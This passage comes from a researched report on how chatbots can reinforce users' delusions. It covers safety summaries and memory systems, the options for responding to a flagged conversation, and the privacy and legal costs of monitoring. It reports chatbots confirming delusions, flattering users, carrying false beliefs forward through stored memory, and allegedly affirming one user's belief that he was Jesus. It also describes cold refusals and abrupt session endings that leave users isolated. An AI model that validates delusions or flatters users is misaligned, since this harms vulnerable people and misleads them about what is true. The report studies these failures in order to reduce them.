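| Assess delusion and write guidance | 0.60 | 0.33 | 45% | 58% |

*The two middle columns are for conversations with a delusion.*

Summarising produced the worst results in every column. The odds that a reply would advise the user to seek help fell by 39 per cent, a statistically significant drop. The increase in delusion confirmation was less certain because it was significant only when a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged the replies. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that the summary made the model restate the delusion just before answering.

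This experiment shows the risk of careless summaries more than it tests safety notes. The model that wrote the summary had been agreeing with the user, and it was prompted only to summarise the dialogue so far, with no mention of risk or evidence. The summary also seems to have been added to a fairly short conversation rather than replacing a long one. Because the simulated users reacted to each reply, the conversations diverged, so the results combine the direct effect of the summaries with the effects of everything that followed.

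In the best condition, a model named the delusion and then recommended how to reply to it. Guidance alone did not help, because a model that had missed the delusion could not give advice about it. When models assessed only distress, just 3.7 per cent of their recommendations in delusional conversations contained a delusion-related term. A stored note that a user is in distress may therefore be of little use if it leaves out the belief behind the distress. The fixed safety instruction, which stores nothing and needs no extra step, produced almost half the best condition's improvement on delusion confirmation, although its effect could have been due to chance.

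Even the best condition depended on the model detecting the delusion, and some models did this badly. OLMo missed 80 per cent of the delusional turns. Llama 3.1 8B missed 9 per cent, but it wrongly flagged a delusion in 62 per cent of the turns without one. In one of those turns, a woman wanted to try sage and lavender oil instead of her mother's hospital medication and felt that the doctors had given up. The model labelled this a spiritual delusion, and its reply questioned her about the doctors instead of responding to her worry about her mother.

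Qwen was the best detector, with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent. But half of the test conversations were delusional. If only 0.07 per cent were, the same detector would raise more than fifty false alarms for each correct one. The detectors also could only label the study's three types of delusion, and a belief like Brooks's, about mathematics and encryption, might not have fitted any of them.

### How a summary goes wrong

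A summary can easily present a user's claim as established fact, because summaries drop phrases such as "the user thinks" and "the chatbot calculated" to save space. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect in three commercial memory systems, which extract short statements from a conversation and supply them to the model later. In each test, a simulated user expressed a misconception in one conversation. The researchers then checked whether a model that had answered a related question correctly on its own would switch to the answer implied by the misconception.

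On moral questions with a widely agreed answer, GPT-5.2 switched positions about 6 per cent of the time with the full conversation and 41 per cent with notes from a system called Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions, at about 1 per cent and 4 per cent. Mem0 mostly stored what the user had said and left out the chatbot's objections, so making the chatbot more critical in the original conversation barely changed the result.

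A prose summary that recorded what both sides had said did much better than Mem0's notes, reducing the switching rate on moral questions to 12.8 per cent. The summary was about as long as typical memory notes, so length does not explain the improvement. But the rate was still about twice that with the full conversation. Together with Aquilina and colleagues' results, this suggests that a good summary is a reasonable substitute when the transcript is unavailable, but adding a neutral summary to a transcript the model can already read may make things worse.

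Notes that include the chatbot's side of the conversation must also show who said what. Bensal and colleagues tried relabelling the chatbot's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would store them. This halved the switching rate, but Mem0 then often recorded the misconception and its correction as one confused opinion held by the user. The same mistake in a safety note might make it look as if the surveyor doubted his earthquake method when only the chatbot had raised doubts.

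If a summary accepts the user's premise, the chatbot may find it harder to challenge that premise later. Aquilina and colleagues examined replies in the final four turns that followed at least four consecutive replies accepting the user's premises. In delusional conversations, 24 per cent of these replies advised the user to seek help, compared with 60 per cent in the controls. Part of this gap may reflect differences between models, because the weaker ones accepted more premises and advised users to seek help less often. In Mehta and colleagues' fitted model, the influence of one delusional reply fades within a few turns, but a stored summary could prolong it by bringing the same premise back at the start of every conversation.

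Summaries can also lose gradual change. Many systems write each new summary from the previous one and the latest messages, so a detail lasts only if every rewrite keeps it. If each rewrite had a 95 per cent chance of keeping a given detail, the detail would have only a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty rewrites. Early doubts are especially likely to disappear, because by turn 310 the surveyor's "just a hunch" looks out of date. The latest summary would correctly record that he is certain but omit that he became certain in nine days.

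An ordinary memory system is supposed to replace old information, so if a user moves from Leeds to York, it should forget Leeds. A monitor should instead add dated entries and keep the earlier ones, because the difference between them is the warning sign. Bensal and colleagues' summaries had no means of reconciling new information with old, and the researchers expected them to get worse as contradictions built up, but a record of someone's beliefs needs to preserve some of those contradictions.

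Finally, a note can make a temporary error permanent. If a classifier mistakes a chapter of a novel for a delusion, the mistake affects one reply, but if it enters a stored record, every model that later reads the record may treat the novelist as ill. Because a classifier's errors cluster, further false entries may seem to confirm the first.

Quoting the message behind each stored entry would let a later model or a human reviewer correct mistakes in the entry. Entries could also expire, as OpenAI's safety summaries do, but a short time limit would suit a suicidal crisis better than a belief that develops over many months, because deleting the early entries would remove the baseline for measuring how the belief has changed.

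### Ordinary memory can carry a delusion forward

Most chatbot memory exists to make replies more personal. OpenAI says the information ChatGPT draws from past chats can change as it updates what is most useful to remember. Safety summaries work separately, and OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that turning off memory does not turn off the limited safety context from earlier conversations. A personal memory of the surveyor might record that he likes discussing his earthquake method, but a safety note would need to record that nobody has checked the method.

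A chatbot with personal memory can defer to a user's stored beliefs on questions that need an objective answer, where those beliefs should have no bearing. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of what chatbots should forget, calls this "memory-induced sycophancy". *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests for the same problem, including cases in which a system retrieves an old belief for a new task that requires factual evidence. The user does not have to repeat the belief, so even a careful reader of the new conversation might not see why the chatbot is agreeing with it.

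Such memories affect later answers even when the chatbot itself decides what to save. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models running as personal agents, which write notes for later use. In the first chat of each test, a user made a questionable claim, such as that throwing things away is never the right way to deal with clutter. The second chat contained neutral questions that didn't mention the claim. When asked to write a decluttering guide for clients, one agent advised cataloguing and keeping everything.

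The agents' later answers relied on the claim in 68.1 per cent of tests when they had saved it, and in 35.6 per cent when they hadn't. Agents were more likely to save claims they had already accepted, which could explain some of the gap, but when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, the gap was still 28.4 percentage points. The notes also tended to make the claims sound more reliable. In 38.8 per cent of runs, the agent recorded the claim as a settled preference, fact or procedure, and in 25 per cent it dropped the source.

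Newer models do better. In one of the two agent systems, the average failure rate fell from 71 per cent with GPT-5.5 to 15 per cent with GPT-6 Sol. But across the newest models from four companies, answers still relied on the claim more often if the agent had saved it (40.8 per cent of the time) than if it hadn't (16.8 per cent). The claims were mistaken opinions and advice, not delusions, and nobody has run a comparable test with beliefs like Brooks's.

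A California lawsuit may provide a real example. According to Brinsa's *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow*, Michael Lines told ChatGPT that he had bipolar disorder, named his medication and said he feared he was having a delusion. The suit alleges that GPT-4o still affirmed that he was Jesus, and that the exchanges continued after he survived an overdose. These allegations are unproven, and the role of ChatGPT's memory is unclear. If they are accurate, Lines had given the chatbot the facts that a safety note should preserve, including his diagnosis, his medication and his fear that he was having a delusion.

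Once a memory system has stored a false belief, correcting it in conversation may not be enough. In Bensal and colleagues' tests, the switching rate on moral questions fell from 42.1 to 6.9 per cent when users admitted their mistake before Mem0 wrote its notes. Mao and colleagues had users retract a claim after the agent had had a chance to save it, and in one agent system this reduced failures only from 36.3 to 33.6 per cent. Asking the agent to correct or delete the note lowered the rate to 30.3 per cent, and telling it to treat all its notes as unverified lowered it to 27.8 per cent. The two studies used different models and questions, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the timing of a correction matters. If ChatGPT had saved a note in mid-May 2025 that Brooks had discovered a new kind of mathematics, the note might have remained in place for the next conversation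 even after ChatGPT admitted at the end of the month that the discovery was false.

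## What should a chatbot do when a conversation looks harmful?

After a monitor flags a conversation, the company has to choose a response. A poor choice can leave the user just as convinced of the distorted belief and more alone. The main options differ in how they affect the belief and the user's relationship with the chatbot.

| Response | Likely effect on the belief | Likely effect on the relationship | Cost if the alarm is false |
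|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to discuss the topic | Stops new endorsement, leaves the belief in place | Can feel like rejection | A legitimate project stalls |
| End or cap the session | The same, until the user opens a new chat | Breaks it abruptly | Lost work |
| Suggest a break | Allows time for sleep and second thoughts | Little change | A brief interruption |
| Start again without the history | The chatbot may assess the idea afresh | A familiar character may vanish | The user has to explain everything again |
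| Switch to a more careful model | Replaces endorsement with scrutiny | A sudden change of manner | A stiffer reply |
| Change tone and stay engaged | Can introduce doubt and counter-evidence | Mostly preserves it | A question to answer |
| Bring in another person | Adds an outside view | Adds human support, or causes a quarrel | Embarrassment and lost trust |

Current answers to this question are reasoned guesses. The 2026 studies that compare responses to delusional users rely on simulated users, and none appears to have measured the effects on real people. Aquilina and colleagues write that only a prospective study with clinical oversight could establish whether a given pattern of replies worsens psychosis. Mehta and colleagues call for research on how refusals and corrections affect delusional conversations. For now, the evidence has to come from related areas such as psychotherapy, crisis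 lines and experiments on conspiracy beliefs.

### Refusing or ending the conversation

Refusing a request for bomb-making instructions works because withholding them prevents the harm. In a gradual spiral, there is nothing comparable to withhold. If ChatGPT had refused to discuss Chronoarithmics in the second week, it would have stopped strengthening Allan Brooks's belief, but he would still have held it. He might even have taken the refusal as confirmation, since ChatGPT had already told him that experts were silent because his findings were so serious.

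Morrin compares a hard refusal to a psychotherapist walking out of the room when the conversation gets difficult. Premature or imposed endings are common in psychotherapy and are associated with poorer outcomes. Patients tend to do better when they and the therapist repair a breach in their relationship. People who contact crisis lines often improve during the contact, and an unplanned disconnection can interrupt both the effort to calm them and the aftercare. Morrin adds that this evidence doesn't prove any specific chatbot rule is harmful.

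The comparison has two weaknesses. Patients who are getting worse may be more likely to leave therapy, so the poor outcomes may partly explain the early endings. Therapists and crisis workers also usually help, whereas in a spiral the conversation itself may be causing harm. The man in Shah and Morrin's case report recovered while his care plan barred him from using ChatGPT, although he was also receiving treatment. The evidence from therapy is a stronger reason to avoid ending a conversation coldly than to avoid ending it at all.

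Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, use the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the damage a chatbot does by ending a conversation coldly. Their example is an anonymous social media user who had felt complete empathy from a chatbot until an automated safety warning interrupted, leaving the user distressed and isolated. They propose a staged ending in which the chatbot acknowledges the distress, explains its limits in plain words, offers two to four safe options and helps plan the next step. This is an untested design hypothesis, and some of the sample wording would be risky for a user whose beliefs are becoming more distorted. One line refers to what is "safe for both of us", which a user who thinks the chatbot is sentient could take as confirmation.

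Some Claude models can already end conversations. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that the company introduced the feature mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare, as a last resort with persistently abusive users. Anthropic directs Claude not to use it when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can immediately open a new chat or continue from an edited earlier message, so the feature would do little to stop a determined user's spiral.

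### Caps, breaks and fresh starts

Microsoft tried a much blunter limit in 2023, after its Bing chatbot produced disturbing material late in a long conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. The company limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, and cleared the context after each session. Microsoft raised the session limit to 6 turns within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*.

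Microsoft set Bing's daily limit to control the model's behaviour, but such a cap would also have slowed Brooks down. His 5,000 exchanges in 21 days come to about 240 a day, nearly five times that limit. The cap would also have stopped anyone revising a thesis or debugging a program with the chatbot, which is a serious drawback because so few long conversations are spirals.

A reminder to take a break is far less disruptive. OpenAI added gentle reminders for long sessions in 2025, but its announcement gives no figures on how many people follow them. In Ghosh and colleagues' mathematical model of spirals, a break would weaken the belief, while in Chandra and colleagues' model the belief would stay the same. Neither model includes sleep or a conversation with a friend, which may be the most useful parts of a break.

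Clearing the context affects the chatbot more than the user. Moore and colleagues' replay tests suggest that a model is less likely to give delusional replies when it has less of the old conversation to continue. But the user keeps the belief and can paste the old material back in, as one of the harmed users did. The chatbot also loses all evidence of how the belief developed.

A system could avoid some of these problems by leaving the conversation open and showing the user a second opinion from a model that has not seen the chat, like the one Brooks got from Gemini.

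### Switching to a more careful model

In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon pass some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. OpenAI had found that these models, which work through a problem before answering, apply safety guidelines more consistently. By the end of the month, the company was testing the system. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system switches models message by message, that each switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask.

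Moore and colleagues' replays give some reason to expect that switching models would improve the replies, since GPT-5.4 rarely endorsed a delusion even in conversations that had gone wrong with other chatbots. But a router that decides message by message is itself a turn-level policy. A cheerful message about number theory might not trigger it, and after one careful reply the original model would resume with almost all of the old history in its context.

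Users may also resent the change. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, a Reddit user wrote in a post that received 10,000 upvotes that the old model had helped them through anxiety and depression. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that OpenAI soon promised to bring GPT-4o back. Someone attached to a chatbot's familiar manner may dismiss whatever its replacement writes. The switch is less jarring if ChatGPT mentions it only when asked, but that could seem sinister to a user who already suspects that hidden people are interfering.

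### Acknowledging distress without endorsing the belief

Clinicians treat a person's feelings separately from the belief behind them. Aquilina and colleagues describe "non-collusive empathy", which means acknowledging that the experience is real to the person without agreeing with the delusion, and turning towards coping, safety and professional help. Lincolnshire Partnership NHS Foundation Trust's *Talking to someone with Delusions, Unusual Beliefs or Hallucinations* advises people neither to dismiss a delusion nor to agree with it. Rethink Mental Illness' *Should you argue with someone’s delusions?* suggests telling someone who believes their food is poisoned, "I can see you're worried. Let's talk to someone who can help."

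Suppose the retired surveyor who predicts earthquakes from tide tables writes at 3 a.m. that he has no doubt left, cannot sleep and must warn the council by Friday or people will die. A colluding chatbot would help him draft the warning, and a blunt one would call the theory nonsense. A reply closer to clinical practice might be:

> That sounds frightening, and you must be exhausted. I don't believe tide tables can predict earthquakes. I was also wrong to tell you those three matches were a fair test, because I found them after we already knew the dates. Has anyone else checked the method? Could you talk to your sister tomorrow, before you contact the council?

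If he answers that his sister wouldn't understand, the chatbot could ask what happened when they last spoke, without returning to the tide tables. If he insists that it write the warning, it could decline, explain why, and ask about his sleep.

Admitting a mistake goes beyond ordinary clinical practice. Unlike a psychiatrist meeting the surveyor for the first time, the chatbot has spent nine days supplying him with evidence. If it offered only sympathy, its false results would remain uncorrected.

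Chatbots sometimes endorse a user's false beliefs when they validate the user's feelings. In Aquilina and colleagues' simulations, 73 to 81 per cent of the open-weight models' emotionally validating replies to delusional users also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm. In the matched conversations without delusions, 28 to 38 per cent of such replies were unsafe. Long runs of emotional validation were associated with less advice to seek help, whether or not the user had a delusion. Of the two models that almost never confirmed a delusion, Claude Haiku 4.5 was more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5. The weaker models did best when they first assessed whether the user held a delusion and then wrote themselves guidance on how to reply.

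A chatbot can also weaken a good correction by seeming to agree first. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, one rater noted that GPT-5 consistently challenged a user's false claims but often opened with a short statement that seemed to validate them. A user looking for agreement might remember only the opening.

OpenAI's own model reply is firmer than the clinical examples. When a user believes planes are stealing their thoughts, ChatGPT answers, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It then offers grounding exercises, suggests a friend or professional, and invites the user to keep talking. Experts often disagree about such replies. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge responses to serious mental health situations, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

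### Does arguing help?

Psychiatrists have reason to be cautious about contradicting delusions. *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?* analysed recordings of five psychiatrists with 14 patients, and notes that simply arguing about whether a delusion is true is unlikely to win immediate agreement. According to *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder*, a review of clinical practice, these psychiatrists most often asked what the patient believed and why. When they challenged the patient's logic or suggested other explanations, the patient often became defensive. But earlier research found that patients wanted to talk about their beliefs, and that doctors' reluctance to discuss them hindered engagement.

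Experiments on conspiracy beliefs support a more direct approach, which is to answer the belief with reasons and evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had 2,193 American adults describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In the first of two experiments, an AI that answered with reasons and evidence lowered confidence by an average of 10.9 points. An AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument relied more on stories and appeals to empathy, and lowered confidence by 3.8 points. Presenting the exchange as a debate did not detectably weaken the effect, though the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

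In the second experiment, the evidence-based conversation lowered confidence by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points for a chat about an unrelated topic. A single tailored message lowered it by 11.8 points. One well-informed reply can evidently have some effect, even on people who start out fairly sure.

These participants were not delusional, and the AI had not spent weeks helping to build their beliefs. Most still leaned towards the theory afterwards. The experiments measured confidence immediately after the conversation, so they do not show whether the change lasted. Popular conspiracy theories also have published rebuttals, unlike a theory that a user recently invented.

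The two bodies of evidence are compatible if they concern different kinds of people. Delusions resist contrary evidence, while many other distorted beliefs, like Brooks's, can yield to it. A chatbot cannot know in advance which kind of belief a user holds, but it can present the strongest counter-evidence once, clearly, and watch how the user responds. If the user becomes frightened or explains everything away, more argument is unlikely to help, and the chatbot should turn the conversation to sleep, safety and other people.

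### Bringing in another person

In May 2026, OpenAI began offering adults a way to involve someone they know. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature with these steps:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
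3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the case, aiming to do so within an hour.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a brief notice with the general reason and a request to check in, but no chat details.

Delusion alone cannot trigger a notice under OpenAI's stated criteria. The announcement mentions only self-harm, and OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact*, the help page for contacts, mentions only suicide. A user who was convinced that he had broken the world's encryption and was barely sleeping would not meet the criteria if he never mentioned harming himself.

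The feature also depends on people setting it up before they need it. When a producer opened a new account for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), ChatGPT did not mention Trusted Contact. When she asked about it, ChatGPT at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. People who feel suicidal may not want to burden anyone, and people in a grandiose spiral may see no reason to involve anyone because they feel better than ever.

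Extending the notices to delusions would raise harder problems. A relative who receives a suicide warning can ask directly about suicide, using questions from OpenAI's help page. It is much less clear how to respond to a message that someone may hold an unsupported belief. The contact may share the belief, as some of Brooks's friends did, or the belief may be about the contact. Morrin cites a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, after months of conversations in which ChatGPT appeared to validate his belief that she had poisoned him and was secretly monitoring him. A notice to the mother might have warned her in time, but it might also have strengthened her son's belief that she was monitoring him.

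Encouraging the user to contact someone leaves the choice with the user and avoids the privacy loss of having an outsider read the chat. But it fails whenever the user declines.

### Matching the response to the certainty

A company can compare the good that a response does when the alarm is right with the harm it does when the alarm is wrong. If *p* is the probability that the user is in a spiral, *B* the benefit in a true case and *C* the cost in a false one, the response is worthwhile when

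*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

or, put another way, when the odds of a spiral are higher than *C*/*B*.

In the earlier base-rate example, one flag from the two-stage detector left odds of about 1 to 143 that the user was in a spiral. Suppose that asking whether anyone else has checked the idea does 200 times as much good for a user in a spiral as it does harm by mildly annoying a user who isn't. The chatbot should ask after that one flag. Suppose instead that calling a relative does only twice as much good when the user is in a spiral as it does harm when the user isn't. The company should wait to call until the probability of a spiral exceeds one in three. If it called after one flag, it would falsely alarm about 143 families for every one with a relative in a spiral.

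A gentle question also produces new evidence. After one flag from the LLM judge, the probability of a spiral was 3.6 per cent. If 60 per cent of people in a spiral answer by explaining why no outside check is needed, and only 10 per cent of other people do, that answer raises the probability to about 18 per cent. Any other answer lowers it to about 1.6 per cent. These response rates are invented, and a company would have to measure the real ones, but they illustrate how a gentle response can help a company decide whether a more disruptive one is justified.

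Even minor interventions become a burden when a system repeats them. A novelist who has to confirm every evening that the prophet in her book is fictional may switch to another chatbot, and Morrin warns that excessive interruption can drive users away. A sensible rule would be to ask once, remember the answer, and ask again only when something changes. If flags continue on separate days and the user's certainty keeps rising without outside support, the system could move to an explicit correction, a second opinion or a more careful model.

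The stakes matter as well as the certainty. A large enough *B* justifies a drastic response even when *p* is small. If someone writes that they are on a rooftop and have learned to fly, the chatbot should urge them to move away from the edge and call for help at once, even though the message may be a line from a story.

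## What does monitoring whole conversations cost in privacy?

A message filter can process a message and discard it within a second. A monitor that looks for gradual belief distortion has to store some information from earlier turns, and if the distortion develops over several chats, it also has to link those chats to one person. It then produces an estimate of that person's state of mind, which they never volunteered and may dispute.

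For many users, monitoring whole conversations mainly adds an estimate of their mental state to the data already held about them. ChatGPT normally keeps chats until the user deletes them, so a judge model that reads a saved transcript and stores only a verdict hardly increases the amount of data OpenAI holds. But that verdict may label a man as possibly delusional when the transcript shows him talking about number theory. An employer or an estranged spouse's lawyer could do much more with the verdict than with the transcript, even if the verdict was wrong.

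### What each design has to store

The table compares the main designs. Its sizes are rough figures for a conversation as long as Allan Brooks's, and its flags are the eight labels that Akpinar and colleagues give each reply.

| Stored record | Size | How long it has to last | Who or what has to read it | What an outsider would learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags on the chatbot's replies | 5 kilobytes | Until the company has counted them, or for weeks if it looks for patterns in one account | Software, and engineers who see totals | How the chatbot behaved |
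| Running score | A few bytes | One turn, after which a new total replaces it | Software | That a system rated the conversation as risky, but not why |
| Safety summary | 2 kilobytes | Weeks or months | The chatbot, and perhaps human reviewers | The belief, the person's condition and perhaps their plans |
| Full transcript | 7 megabytes | As long as the monitor may need to reread it | A judge model, and human reviewers after an alarm | Everything both sides wrote |

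A record's length is a poor guide to its sensitivity. A thief would need more than 70 hours to read Brooks's whole transcript, but only about a minute to read a 300-word note about him. Such a note resembles a psychiatric file, which criminals can use for blackmail. In 2020, a blackmailer who had the patient records of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, demanded money from thousands of patients individually.

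A running score reveals the least about a user, but it is also the hardest record to dispute. A novelist can correct a summary that presents her plot as her beliefs, but she can't tell from a score of 3.4 that the same mistake was made.

The decay factor also determines how long the score retains information from earlier turns. If the total shrinks by a tenth each turn, a reply from fifty turns ago contributes only half a per cent of its original value. This protects the user's privacy, but it also makes such a monitor miss slow change, because detecting that a hunch became a certainty over nine days requires a record of the original hunch.

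People, as well as software, may read these records. When OpenAI's automated systems flag an account for possible violence, trained staff assess the message, the surrounding conversation and any relevant patterns of behaviour over time, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The company says it limits their access and binds them to confidentiality. A proposed class action by two ChatGPT users alleges that outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The allegation is unproven. In an earlier privacy case, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had agreed to its terms of use and privacy policy, which warn that prompts may go to third parties, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports.

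### When a court overrides a deletion promise

OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, a week after Brooks asked about pi, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. She issued the order in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.* (2025), a case that the New York Times and other publishers had brought. According to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*, OpenAI did not tell users until 5 June, about three weeks after it had begun keeping their deleted and temporary chats. If Brooks had deleted his conversation during his spiral, OpenAI would have had to keep it.

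OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company still held some chats from April to September of that year, but no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Only a small legal and security team could open the stored data. *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) notes a further exception for accounts that the New York Times had flagged.

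In January 2026 a federal judge in the same litigation upheld orders requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had objected that full disclosure would invade users' privacy, and had proposed searching the logs and producing only the relevant ones. The company argued that 99.99 per cent of the transcripts, all but about 2,000, had nothing to do with the case, The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports. OpenAI planned to anonymise the logs, but removing names would do little to protect someone like Brooks, whose theory, job and home town would identify him.

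None of this had anything to do with safety monitoring, but it matters to anyone designing a monitor because a company can promise that a note about a user's state of mind will expire in 30 days, and a court in an unrelated case can order the company to keep it longer. The preservation order did not affect business customers whose contracts rule out any storage, because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve.

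Chats may also have less legal protection than other private messages. On 3 December 2026 a California judge ordered the release of most of the ChatGPT logs of the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February. OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, a US law that limits providers' disclosure of users' electronic communications. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The case is unusual because the user is dead and many of the chats had already appeared in the press, but ordinary disputes can also expose chats. The Washington Post found 12 legal cases that had used chat histories, according to Bradbury's *Your AI chats could be used in court* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called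 for an "AI privilege" comparable to the confidentiality of talking to a lawyer or doctor.

The chance that a government will request any one user's data is small. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, plus 28 emergency requests and 620 for other data such as account details. OpenAI now contacts the authorities on its own initiative more often than that.

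### Referrals to police and relatives

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, nearly three times the average quarterly number of government requests for content earlier in the year. The company did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how many users they were drawn from (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), so nobody outside OpenAI can estimate the rate of false alarms. The company's criterion is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but it applies this flexibly and does not require a user to have mentioned a target, a method and a time.

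Some referrals probably protect people. *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, describes a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida who began by discussing a break-up with ChatGPT and moved on to detailed plans to kill his former girlfriend. He told the chatbot that she did not know about the threats. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI banned the future attacker's account eight months before the shooting but did not alert the police. Altman has apologised for not alerting them, though no one can know whether an alert would have prevented the attack.

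Other cases are less clear. Brazilian authorities held a farmer for 54 days over chats about killing his son and attacking police officers. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. In Argentina, an FBI alert led police to a 15-year-old who had allegedly discussed a school shooting with ChatGPT. Police seized phones and tactical clothing but reported no guns, according to the AI Incident Database.

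The Brazilian lawyer's complaint would matter even more in a delusional spiral. Someone who read only Brooks's messages would see him claim that he could break the world's encryption, but wouldn't see that the chatbot had told him he could.

None of these people came to police attention merely for holding a strange belief, and OpenAI's criteria would not allow a referral for that alone. But delusions can include threats, and police contact can itself be dangerous. In April 2025 police shot and killed a man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder who had come to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT. OECD's *Fatal Police Shooting After AI-Driven Psychosis Involving ChatGPT* (2025) records that he had threatened the company's staff. Morrin calls the death "suicide by cop". The man's father, not a company, had called the police, but an automated referral could create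 the same kind of encounter.

Futurism also warned that a malicious person could impersonate someone and type threats into ChatGPT to get armed police sent to that person's home. A long conversation history could protect people from this, because months of consistent conversation are much harder to fake than one message.

Notifying a relative causes a different kind of harm. OpenAI gives parents and trusted contacts limited information rather than the chat itself, but even a vague warning reveals something. If a woman has chosen her husband as her contact and is using the chatbot to plan how to leave him, a message asking him to check on her could put her at risk. A teenager who is losing their faith might also have reason to fear a notice to devout parents.

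Storing notes also makes false alarms more harmful. In the earlier base-rate calculation, more than 99 per cent of flagged replies went to people who were not in a spiral. If every flag produced a note, nearly all the notes would wrongly suggest a mental health problem. Checking the flags by hand would reduce the errors but expose more chats to human reviewers. At five minutes each, reviewing the 13.6 million flags in that calculation would take more than 1.1 million hours.

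### Holding back

A Florida woman arrested in the autumn of 2026 told police that she had used Claude like a "diary". She had allegedly written that she planned to shoot up a sheriff's office; Anthropic's software flagged the chat for an employee, and the company then informed the police (Wilkins, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, 2026). Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) counts this as one of two Anthropic referrals within six weeks and notes that the company had published no threshold for making them.

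People who read about such cases may stop confiding in chatbots. Someone who might have written "I think I'm losing my mind" could keep it to themselves or move to a service with no safeguards. The monitor would then miss evidence like Brooks's repeated requests for a reality check, which were among the clearest signs of trouble in his conversation. The size of this effect is unknown, and it probably depends on what users think will happen to them. A person may accept a chatbot that remembers a worry and asks about it later, but object to one that might report the worry to a stranger.

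Monitoring creates a particular problem with users who fear surveillance. The man in Sterna and colleagues' 30-day script begins by asking whether companies might be tracking his data. If the chatbot keeps notes on his state of mind, it has to tell him so to answer honestly. A reassuring denial would be false, and if he found out, he would learn that his suspicion was right.

### What the law requires

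Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data about a person's health, including mental health, unless an exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the article also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact only by inference. A score for how delusional a user seems would therefore very probably count as health data, even if the user never mentioned an illness.

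The most obvious exception is explicit consent, which users do not give by accepting general terms of use. Another allows processing to protect someone's vital interests, but only if the person the data is about is physically or legally unable to consent. That might cover a user unconscious after an overdose, but not a man absorbed in a theory of numbers. A third exception, for substantial public interest, needs a basis in EU or national law.

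Flags on a chatbot's replies are easier to defend under Article 9 of the GDPR, because a label such as "claimed to have emotions" describes the chatbot rather than the user. That defence weakens once a company totals each account's flags to find users in trouble. The GDPR also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it.

In the United States, the main health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it does not usually apply to a chatbot that someone uses at home. Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by algorithm. The company needs consent to collect this information unless collecting it is necessary to provide a product or service the consumer requested. A chatbot company could argue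 that safety is part of the service, but it is not obvious that a user who asked for help with mathematics also requested a mental health assessment. Nevada has a similar law, though only Washington's lets individuals sue.

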